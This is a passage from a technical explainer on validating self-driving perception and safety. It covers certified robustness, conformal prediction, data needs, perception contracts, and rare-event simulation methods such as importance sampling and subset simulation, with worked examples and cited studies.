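Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and $f$ outputs "pedestrian" for at least 99% of noisy copies. Then $p_B$ is at most 1%, and $R$ is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of size 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A change of size 0.58 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image alters each colour value by less than half a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255.

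Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it only has to run them, but it usually needs tens of thousands of passes per image, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Adding more passes increases the certified radius only slightly. At 99.9% confidence, the radius is 0.80 if the network gives the same answer on all of 10,000 noisy copies, and 0.95 if it does so on all of 100,000. Engineers often have to train the network on noisy images as well, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation, which cut the computation per image nearly tenfold in tests on two standard sets of photographs.

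The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. If a company certifies $g$ but installs $f$ in the car because $f$ needs only one pass per image, the guarantee does not cover the classifier the car uses.

### Near a recorded image

Verification and smoothing both show that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to a recorded image, but they don't show that the answer is correct. A network that reports an empty road for every input is also stable. A certificate is therefore useful only where the original answer was right, and engineers need labelled images to know that.

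Most pedestrians the car will meet don't lie close to any recorded image in this sense. If the person stands a step to the left or wears a lighter coat, thousands of pixel values change by far more than any certificate above allows. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) also criticizes the usual certificates for covering only a narrow subset of the changes that occur when a camera forms an image. It offers a way to verify a network against three-dimensional camera movement, with a runway classifier as its case study. The method needs mostly flat scenes, such as road markings and traffic signs. A pedestrian emerging from behind a van is not flat, and a moving camera reveals parts of the person that the first image didn't contain.

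Certifying a random sample of images still gives some statistical information about new scenes. If a tool certifies 66% of the sample, it would certify roughly 66% of further images from the same source. But a claim that all but 5 in 100,000 would pass needs as large a sample as any other claim about a rate that low. Each proof covers a test image and slight variations of it, which protects against sensor noise or deliberate tampering but does little about unfamiliar pedestrians.

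### Margins from held-out data

Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box and measures its errors on a calibration set, labelled data that the engineers did not use for training. Suppose the company wants to know by how much perception may overestimate the distance to a pedestrian. It records $n$ encounters, computes the error $s_i$ in each, sorts the errors and takes the $k$th smallest as its margin $q$, where

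$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil, \qquad\text{which ensures}\qquad P(s_{n+1}\le q)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

With 99 encounters and $\alpha$ = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the planner treats each pedestrian as 1.2 metres closer than the perception system estimates.

This works because, if the next encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, regardless of how the network works or what shape the error distribution has. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) gives the general form of the guarantee for driving perception, in which a set of answers $C(X)$ contains the true answer $Y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

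A distance margin is useless when perception doesn't report the pedestrian at all. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reviewed conformal methods for object detection and found that several guarantee only the boxes or classes of objects the detector has already found. An exception is SeqCRC, from Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, which begins with the detector's confidence threshold, the score above which it reports an object. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ reduces misses and increases false alarms. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

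$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed in the calibration images. The extra term allows for the possibility that the next image is as bad as it could be. Sometimes no threshold works, because the detector gives some objects no score however low the threshold goes.

### Twenty thousand encounters

The same formula shows what the company's allowance would cost. Count each encounter as a single miss or success. Even if perception misses nobody in the calibration set, so that $\hat R$ is zero, the remaining term must be no larger than 5 in 100,000. That requires

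$$n \ge \frac{1}{0.00005}-1 = 19{,}999 \text{ encounters}.$$

This is a third of the 60,000 that the budget requires for detection, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, and the company collects only one. Suppose it uses the largest of 19,999 distance errors as its margin. The chance that later errors exceed this margin more often than 5 times in 100,000 is

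$$(1-0.00005)^{19{,}999}\approx 37\% .$$

To reduce that chance to 5%, the company needs about 59,900 encounters, the same number as in a failure-free test. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, derive this minimum for a related method that gives the stronger guarantee. Conformal prediction therefore requires just as much data, but engineers can use that data to choose the margin, whereas a failure-free test only checks a margin they fixed beforehand.

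Published tests use far looser limits. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) tests an object detector at an error level of 10%. Taylor and colleagues allow a detector to miss 20% of objects, which is 4,000 times the hypothetical allowance.

### When conditions shift

The ranking argument fails when the next encounter comes from a different source. Taylor and colleagues took an unmodified YOLOv8x detector and chose its threshold on images from clear days so that it missed at most 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed between 28% and 36%. Choosing new thresholds on night images restored the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. No planner could drive using such a list of detections, even if later software discarded many of the false alarms. A car would also need to know which conditions it is in, and the camera-based weather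 estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not distinguish fog from other conditions.

Patel and Jung found a subtler failure with lidar. They used groups of four detection networks and rejected any detection on which the group was too uncertain. In one test, they chose the threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections under 10%. The share was about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right detections from wrong ones did not fall, so monitoring that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. Wrong detections had become more common and were spread differently over the frames. The evidence is thin because it comes from 24 rainy recordings that also differed from the dry ones in location and traffic.

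Meeting a limit can also be misleading. The thresholds that kept wrong detections below 1% in new conditions did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct ones. A car using such a threshold might avoid braking for an invented pedestrian but hit a real one. Patel and Jung recommend adding a target for missed objects.

A rare variation missing from the calibration set, such as pedestrians hidden by open umbrellas, causes the same problem as one missing from the staged tests. Statisticians can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common, but weighting can't account for a case that isn't in the calibration set.

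### Frames and recordings

Perception data usually comes as video, which makes it easy to overestimate how much there is. If the company films 3,000 encounters for two seconds each at ten images a second, it has 60,000 images of pedestrians, but they show only 3,000 people, each in one set of clothes against one background. The bound therefore depends on the number of encounters, not the number of images. If perception handles all 3,000 encounters correctly, the 95% upper bound is about 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, which is twenty times the allowance.

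Images of the same person are not exact copies, so each recording contains somewhat more information than a single frame. A standard formula for grouped data expresses this. With $m$ images per recording and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, $n$ images determine an average about as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 60,000 images in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 5,700. Extra images also don't supply any extra encounters, and the company's limit applies to encounters.

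Patel and Jung measured how much results depend on whether frames or whole recordings are treated as independent. One of their datasets, nuScenes, has 6,019 validation frames from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds. They ran 240 tests of whether a threshold chosen in one condition still met its limit in another. Treating every frame as independent gave a definite answer in 168 tests, but treating each recording as one unit did so in only 5. At their chosen error level, even selecting a threshold for a limit of 1% takes at least 299 recordings without a wrong detection, about twice as many as nuScenes contains. They add that recordings cut from one continuous drive share a vehicle, a day and the weather, so the number of independent units may be even lower.

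A related error occurs when neighbouring frames end up in both the calibration set and the test set, because the test then largely repeats the calibration. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets* keeps all objects from one image on the same side of the split, and Patel and Jung keep each recording whole in their stricter analysis.

### Contracts between perception and control

A perception contract starts from the controller and asks how wrong perception may be before the car becomes unsafe. Let $x$ be the true state of the car and $e$ the surroundings, including light and weather. Perception reports $h(x,e)$. The contract $M(x)$ is the set of reports the controller can tolerate in state $x$, and $S$ is a set of safe states. Engineers need two statements:

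$$h(x,e)\in M(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S,\ e\in E; \qquad\qquad \text{next}(x,y)\in S\ \text{ for all } x\in S,\ y\in M(x).$$

The first is about the network and has to be tested. The second is about the controller and the car's motion, so engineers can prove it with the methods used for planners.

Lane keeping gives a simple example, with invented numbers. The car must stay within 0.6 metres of the lane centre. In each step the controller corrects half of the offset that perception reports, and wind pushes the car by up to 0.1 metres. If perception is wrong by at most $\eta$, the offset after one step is at most

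$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\,\eta+0.1 .$$

The contract requires the perception error $\eta$ to be no more than 0.4 metres, which keeps the car's drift within 0.6 metres. The proof does not depend on the number of layers in the network or the meaning of its pixels. If worn paint causes errors of 0.5 metres, the car may drift to 0.65 metres and leave its safe region.

According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, earlier researchers built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated aircraft landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. But perception is complex and depends on the surroundings in complicated ways, so engineers check whether it meets the contract only against recorded inputs and outputs. The proof is therefore conditional, like the planner's. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes other work on these two tasks,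 in which researchers replaced the perception network with a simpler one or with a model of how the camera forms its image. Those proofs apply to the car only as far as the replacement resembles the original.

A contract for the invented pedestrian could require perception to report anyone visible 14.3 metres ahead within the planned response time, and to overestimate their distance by no more than one metre. The 14.3 metres is the 13.3 metres the car needs on a dry road plus the one metre of allowed error. The company still has to test the contract on about 60,000 recorded encounters, but it doesn't have to judge whether each error would have caused a collision. Engineers can use a conformal margin to set the distance error the contract allows.

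The two statements above allow no exceptions, while the budget allows 5 in 100,000. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed error limit with a model in which the probability of each perception error lies within a range. Engineers use that model to verify the safety of the whole system, then check the ranges against data from the place where the system will operate. This suits a company that has to report a probability, although establishing narrow ranges at very low probabilities again requires a lot of data.

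### Estimates by situation

An average over all conditions can hide a dangerous one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the ODD into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and keeping a separate estimate for each. If perception detects $r$ people in a situation and misses $s$, and the assessor starts with no opinion, the estimated detection probability is

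$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2} .$$

The method also records how uncertain each estimate is and averages the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs, as in the law of total probability.

Herd and colleagues applied it to a YOLOv12 detector and the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The results for people were as follows.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection probability |
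|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The overall figure looks precise, but it is almost the same as the one for clear days, so readers can't tell from it that the detector missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk. The data include only 22 people in that situation, so the true probability of detecting someone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44, but even 0.44 is far below the average. These figures count every labelled person in single images, including people far away, so they don't measure how often a car would fail to brake.

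The estimates depend on each result being labelled with the correct conditions. If ten clear-day results were mislabelled as fog at dawn, the estimate for fog at dawn would rise from 0.25 to about 0.37. Herd and colleagues ran a similar test and found that mislabelled results gradually make bad situations look like good ones, especially where data is scarce. The method also treats every person as an independent trial, although many of the 24,650 people share an image with others, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. In a simulation with eight situations, the method recovered the true failure rates, but the simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions.

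Estimating each situation separately doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed to show a low miss rate. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the estimated miss probability is $1/(n+2)$, so reaching 5 in 100,000 takes 19,998 encounters, almost exactly the conformal figure. Every situation held to this limit needs that many. The invented company can set looser limits for rare situations. If fog at dawn or dusk accounts for 1 in 1,000 encounters, a miss probability of 1 in 100 there adds only 1 in 100,000 to the total, and reaching an estimate of 1 in 100 takes 98 encounters without a miss. The company would have to collect those encounters deliberately, since ordinary driving would supply only one every 10 million miles.

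## Finding rare failures in simulation and estimating their probability

A simulator can stage the hypothetical pedestrian encounter at any hour and in any weather. As on a test track, finding failures to fix is a different task from estimating whether they happen in at most the permitted 1 in 10,000 encounters. A program that finds a thousand collisions overnight may greatly help engineers improve the car without telling them how often it would fail, because all thousand may depend on sensor errors that would almost never occur.

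*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) further divides the search by goal. A test team can look for any failure, the most likely failure, or the whole range of failures in proportion to how often each would occur. Estimating the probability of failure requires knowing something about the whole range.

The team also needs a probability distribution for whatever varies between runs, such as walking speed, rain and errors in the sensor data. The result is a probability of failure within the simulator, and the company needs separate evidence that it matches the probability on real roads.

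### A million plain runs

Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws each run from that distribution and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, the typical relative error after $N$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}, \qquad\text{so an error of } \varepsilon \text{ requires}\qquad N=\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes 999,900 simulation runs with plain random sampling. A million runs would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10.

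Plain simulation can be affordable when failures are not too rare. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 plain simulations of a commercial self-driving truck in about 26 hours and priced the cloud computer at $1.20 an hour. At that rate, a million runs would cost about $16,000, before any software licences. Showing that the simulated failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free runs, which would cost less than $500. Rarer failures require more efficient methods, because estimating a probability of 1 in 10 million to within 10% takes a billion plain runs, or about $16 million for each version of the software.

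### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing replaces random disturbances with an opponent that learns to cause collisions. At each moment of a simulated run, the opponent chooses a disturbance $a_t$, such as an error in the position that perception reports for another vehicle. The simulator applies it, the driving software reacts, and the process repeats until a collision or the end of the run. The opponent then receives a score:

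$$\sum_t \log p(a_t)\;-\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ended in a collision}\\ k+c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it did not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(a_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, and $k$ and $c$ are constants that the engineers set. The penalty pushes the opponent towards collisions, and the sum favours disturbances that are likely to occur. Over many runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) adjusts the opponent's choices to raise its score. Engineers need access only to the driving software's inputs and the car's behaviour, not to the software's internal workings.

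These methods need to know how probable each disturbance is. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, point out that many simulators don't provide these probabilities, and that errors in a camera image or lidar scan have too many dimensions to search directly. They therefore run the simulated sensors and perception repeatedly, record how far the reported positions are from the true ones, and fit a distribution to those errors. The opponent then chooses position errors instead of errors in the raw sensor data.

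### Learning to generate failures

Diffusion-based failure sampling is designed to find a variety of failures. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, which here consists of sequences of disturbances. Engineers simulate a batch of random sequences, rank them by how close each run came to a collision, and train the model on the most dangerous ones. The model then generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats until it produces failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. The method's samples matched the true range of failures more closely than those of the other methods tested.

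Warner and colleagues applied both methods to the truck. Its maker, Torc Robotics, supported the study and employs three of the researchers. In the study's scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while the truck's perception system gives the wrong position for the car. The researchers trained each method for 1,000 runs and then tested it.

| Method | Test runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
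| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Both methods found collisions that plain simulation missed, but none of these percentages is the truck's failure probability. With no collision in 2,000 plain runs, the 95% upper bound on that probability is about 1 in 670, and the other two rows show only that it isn't zero. Adaptive stress testing's collision percentage also depends on its settings. In tuning runs, a penalty $k$ of 1,000 produced collisions 72% of the time. A penalty of 10,000 raised this to 96%, but with much less probable disturbances.

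The diffusion model had a lower success rate, but the failures it found were more useful. Its collisions involved disturbances about as probable as those in ordinary runs, whereas the collisions from adaptive stress testing were much less probable and closely resembled one another. Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the diffusion model's nine collisions. In four, it would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². In the other five, it could have stopped, so engineers should look at the planner.

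Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution for the position errors. Along the road, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. They treat this as the worst that a sensor specification would allow, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This argument is reasonable for position errors, but the test doesn't include cars that perception misses completely.

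### Correcting for dangerous samples

Importance sampling also simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur, but keeps track of how much more often, so that it can correct the result. Let $p(x)$ be the density of a case $x$ under the ordinary distribution and $q(x)$ its density under the distribution from which the engineers actually sample. The estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

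A failure that the engineers sample a thousand times too often therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

A toy case shows how much this can save. Suppose a single disturbance $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car fails whenever $x$ exceeds 3.72. That happens with probability 1 in 10,000. The engineers instead sample from a bell curve of the same width centred on 3.72, so half the runs fail. The weight is

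$$w(x)=e^{-3.72x+6.92},$$

which is about 1 in 1,000 at the edge of the failure region and smaller beyond it. The failures have an average weight of about 1 in 5,000, and since they make up half of the runs, the estimate comes to 1 in 10,000.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. If $Z$ is the weight for a run that fails and zero for one that doesn't, the typical relative error is

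$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{E[Z^2]}{P^2}-1}.$$

In the toy case the second square root is about 2.05, so getting the error down to 10% takes roughly 420 runs instead of a million. A perfect sampler would generate only failures, in proportion to their ordinary probability. Every weight would then equal $P$, so one run would be enough, but engineers would already have to know $P$ to build such a sampler.

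### Learning where to sample

In practice nobody knows beforehand where the failures are. The cross-entropy method finds a sampling distribution step by step:

1. Draw a batch of cases, from the ordinary distribution in the first round.
2. Simulate them and rank them by a continuous measure of danger, such as the smallest time to collision.
3. Keep the most dangerous few per cent, or every failure once enough of them occur.
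4. Fit a new sampling distribution to the cases kept, weighting each by $w(x)$, and return to step 1.

When the distribution stops improving, the engineers stop changing it and draw new runs from it for the estimate. In the toy case, they keep the top tenth of each batch and refit only the centre of the bell curve. The centre moves from 0 to 1.75, then 3.32, then 3.96. A centre of 3.96 works about as well as one of 3.72.

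*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a whole driving system in realistic simulated traffic. Six vehicles drove along 2 km of a Californian motorway. The researchers varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and gave them different driving styles learned from recordings of real traffic. They counted a run as dangerous if the smallest time to collision fell below a threshold. For a system that drives mainly by lidar, these were the results per 100,000 runs, with standard errors:

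| Threshold | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Plain simulation, 100,000 runs | Plain simulation, 1.3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| 0.15 s | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 8.1 ± 0.8 |
| 0.19 s | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 | 133 ± 3 |
| 0.20 s | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 | 186 ± 4 |

Importance sampling had a smaller error than the same number of plain runs for the rarest events, but no advantage for the most common ones. The gain was much smaller than the factor of more than 2,000 in the toy case, partly because the scenario had several hundred dimensions instead of one. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000, used to learn where to sample. If plain simulation had been given those runs as well, its estimate would have been more precise than importance sampling's at every threshold. For a camera-based system, learning where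 to sample took only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling then produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in Nature, reports much larger gains. The team used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. Such training usually struggles because almost nothing in ordinary driving affects whether a crash occurs. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, the team therefore removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. A gain of 1,000 would reduce the million plain runs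 to 1,000. The team also drove a real car running the Autoware driving software on motorway and city test tracks, with the other traffic simulated by augmented reality.

### The failures that the sampler misses

Feng and colleagues say their speed-up causes no loss of "unbiasedness", meaning that the estimate is right on average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn, but this property gives less protection than it seems to.

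Suppose the toy disturbance is an error in the measured distance to the pedestrian. When the error is above 3.72, the car overestimates the distance so much that it brakes too late. Now suppose the car also fails when the error is below −4, because the measured distance is so short that the software discards the reading as a reflection from the car's own bonnet. This second region adds 0.32 in 10,000, which raises the true failure probability to 1.31 in 10,000.

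A sampler centred on 3.72 produces a value below −4 about once in 170 trillion runs. After 420 runs, the engineers will almost certainly report a failure probability of 1.0 in 10,000, with a standard error of 0.1 in 10,000. This estimate omits about a quarter of the true probability, yet the reported error is as small as before because it measures only the variation among the runs they drew. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because any value below −4 would have a weight of at least 2.9 billion, which on average offsets how rarely such values are drawn.

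The same problem occurs in real experiments. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, simulated a car changing lanes on a motorway while a statistical model of a lidar detector added realistic perception errors. They used the cross-entropy method to train a neural network to produce errors that would make the car break traffic rules. For a rule against obstructing traffic, 100,000 plain runs gave a violation probability of 3.6 in 1,000, while importance sampling gave about 4 in a billion billion. As training went on, the network caused more violations but the estimated probability fell, which suggests it had settled on a few extremely unlikely ones. All five repetitions of the procedure gave tiny values, so repeating it would not have revealed the mistake.

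A subtler error occurred in one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), where the cross-entropy method produced too few failures in two regions and too many in a rarer one between them. A diffusion model represented the failures better, and in its best scenario 21.34% of its samples caused a collision. But to use a diffusion model for importance sampling, engineers must also calculate how likely it was to generate each sample, which is much harder than for a bell curve.

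O'Kelly and colleagues' results for the camera-based system may contain a similar error. At all four thresholds, importance sampling gave a lower probability than plain simulation with the same number of runs. At one threshold, it gave 19 per 100,000, compared with 43 for plain simulation. This could be chance, since the four thresholds share the same runs, or importance sampling could have missed a group of failures. The researchers did not have a longer plain simulation of this system to show which explanation is right.

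### Reaching the failure in stages

Subset simulation avoids having to guess the shape of the failure region. It divides one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Let $f$ be a measure of safety that falls as a run becomes more dangerous, let $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$ be a series of levels, and let the last level be failure itself. Then

$$P(f<L_K)=P(f<L_1)\times P(f<L_2\mid f<L_1)\times\dots\times P(f<L_K\mid f<L_{K-1}).$$

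The engineers start with a batch of ordinary random runs and keep the most dangerous tenth, which sets the first level. They refill the batch with copies of the runs they kept, altering each at random in a way that respects the ordinary distribution and rejecting any alteration that makes the run safer than the level. They repeat this until the level reaches failure, then multiply the fractions of runs that reached each level to estimate the probability of failure. In the toy case with one failure region, the levels are at disturbances of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Getting the error down to 10% would take about 14,000 runs if the copies were independent of one another, but it takes more because the copies resemble the runs they came from.

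This is slower than importance sampling, which took 420 runs, but it handles the region below −4 better. The first batch comes from the ordinary distribution and contains disturbances of both signs. If the safety measure falls in both directions, some runs from each side survive every round. The method still fails when the safety measure does not fall as runs get closer to a failure. Suppose perception loses the pedestrian only when the coat exactly matches the van. Runs with a slightly different coat look perfectly safe, so the procedure does not favor them and may never reach the exact match.

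In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of this method, to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They simulated ten-second stretches of motorway driving with five other vehicles and varying weather, and defined a failure as a time to collision below 0.1 seconds. About 1 in 10,000 runs failed, or one per 1,250 miles. They used 160,000 plain runs as a reference. At that rate, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference has an error of about 25%.

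For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10 compared with the same number of plain runs, but plain simulation was better for events more common than 1 in 1,000. The researchers then trained a second sampler on the failures that splitting had found, using a network whose probabilities can be calculated exactly. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. Unlike O'Kelly and colleagues' comparison, this one gave plain simulation extra runs to match those used to search for failures.

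The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles applies to the simulated traffic, not to motorway driving in general. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and no human driver to take over. The individual failures are still informative. In one, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly assigned high uncertainty to its estimate of where the car ahead was. The planner handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Norden and colleagues point out that testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure. That is a good reason to simulate the whole system even when the company has divided its target between components.

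Innes and Ramamoorthy used another version of splitting, which copies a dangerous run up to the moment the run crosses a level, then simulates the rest again with new perception errors. The table compares the method's average over five repetitions to results from importance sampling and to a reference of 100,000 plain runs.

| Traffic rule | Plain simulation | Splitting | Learned importance sampling |
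|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Splitting gave reasonable estimates for the first three rules, using batches of only 250 runs. For the rarest violation, its estimates were seven times too high on average and varied widely. The results also depended on how many runs were discarded at each level. When that number was poorly chosen, all the remaining runs often had the same safety score, and the procedure could not continue.

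### From an estimate to an upper bound

A safety case needs an upper limit on the failure probability, and the usual standard error can't supply one if the sampler may have missed a region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, solve this by mixing ordinary runs back in. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. The sampling density is then at least $(1-\alpha)\,p(x)$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed

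$$W=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With weights limited in this way, a result known as the empirical Bernstein inequality gives an upper bound that is wrong at most a share $\beta$ of the time:

$$P\le \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the average of the weighted results and $\hat V$ is their sample variance. A good sampler reduces the middle term. The last term, which doesn't depend on the results, allows for failures that never appeared in the sample.

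That allowance greatly increases the number of runs needed. In the toy case with one failure region, take $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 95% confidence. After 420 runs, the last term alone is 2.3%, more than 200 times the probability that the engineers want to bound. Getting the bound to within 10% of the true value takes about 1.2 million runs. Plain simulation would need about 2.7 million for an equally tight upper bound, so importance sampling still cuts the number of runs by more than half, but this is far less than the factor of 2,000 suggested by the estimate.

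In return, the bound still holds when the second region is present. Ordinary runs now produce a disturbance below −4 about once in 35,000, so 1.2 million runs would contain about 34. The bound rises to about 1.5 in 10,000, above the true value of 1.31 in 10,000, even though the engineers never suspected that the region existed.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car braking behind another and on a simulated quadcopter. For the car, importance sampling approached the true probability faster than plain simulation as the number of runs grew. For the quadcopter, their method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 after a million runs at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 0.0143 from plain simulation and a true value of about 0.0137. The true failure probabilities were about 1 in 118 for the car and 1 in 73 for the quadcopter, far higher than the invented company permits, so the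 tests don't show how the method performs at 1 in 10,000.

The guarantee requires independent runs from a sampling distribution whose density the engineers can calculate. It covers a region that no run visited only if the ordinary distribution gives that region its true probability. The ordinary distribution gives zero probability to any kind of situation that the simulator can't produce, so the guarantee doesn't cover those situations.

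*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Mansur Arief and colleagues, 2020) uses the geometry of the failure region instead. It considers normally distributed disturbances and looks for "dominating points". Each one is the most likely failure in its own part of the failure region, and together they must account for every failure. In the toy case with two regions, the dominating points are 3.72 and −4. The engineers then sample from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point. Under further conditions, this method has an "efficiency certificate", a guarantee that the ratio $E[Z^2]/P^2$, and therefore the number of runs needed, grows at most polynomially as failures become rarer. With half the runs sampled around each point, the toy case takes about 560 runs for an error of 10%, and the estimate now includes both regions.

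The certificate doesn't hold if the engineers overlook a dominating point, and Innes and Ramamoorthy object that such methods depend on finding the failure regions first. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) makes this easier by assuming that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. Any case less extreme than a safe run must then also be safe, so one safe run shows that a whole region is safe without simulating the rest of it. Engineers can get an upper bound on the failure probability by counting every case they haven't shown to be safe as a failure.

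This assumption is plausible for some conditions. If the car hits the pedestrian on a wet road, it would presumably hit the same person on ice. The assumption is doubtful for walking speed, because someone who runs may already be across when the car arrives. In the toy case, if the engineers wrongly treat larger values of $x$ as more extreme, they will conclude from a safe run at 3 that everything below 3 is safe, including all the failures below −4. Their bound would then miss this second failure region however many runs they added.

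### What practitioners think

Some of these techniques are already used in industry. Song and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at one car maker to judge research on testing end-to-end systems. One of the papers combined subset simulation with real traffic data, and the practitioners said they already used similar techniques. Their main reservation was the number of dimensions, since even a simple scenario has many quantities that can vary, and they could not tell which of these the published studies had included.

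They also doubted that many of the generated scenarios were realistic, especially those from methods that reward an opponent only for making the car break a requirement. They thought a pedestrian trained to get hit by the car would be a useful addition to their test collection, though they don't use one now. Many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which their current tools can't alter freely, so they can't yet run a method that has to change a scenario thousands of times. They wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, which the published results don't provide because the studies count their runs so differently.

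These are opinions from workshops at a single company, and two of the study's four authors work in the car industry. The practitioners had, however, seen perception miss people partly or completely because the colour of their clothes blended into the background. A simulation that varies only the invented pedestrian's position and speed would never produce that failure.

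## Checking the simulator against the road

If the simulated brakes work slightly too well, or the simulated pedestrian is slightly too easy to see, a million more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. The invented company therefore has to run real tests to measure how much its simulator differs from the road.

### Three parts of the difference

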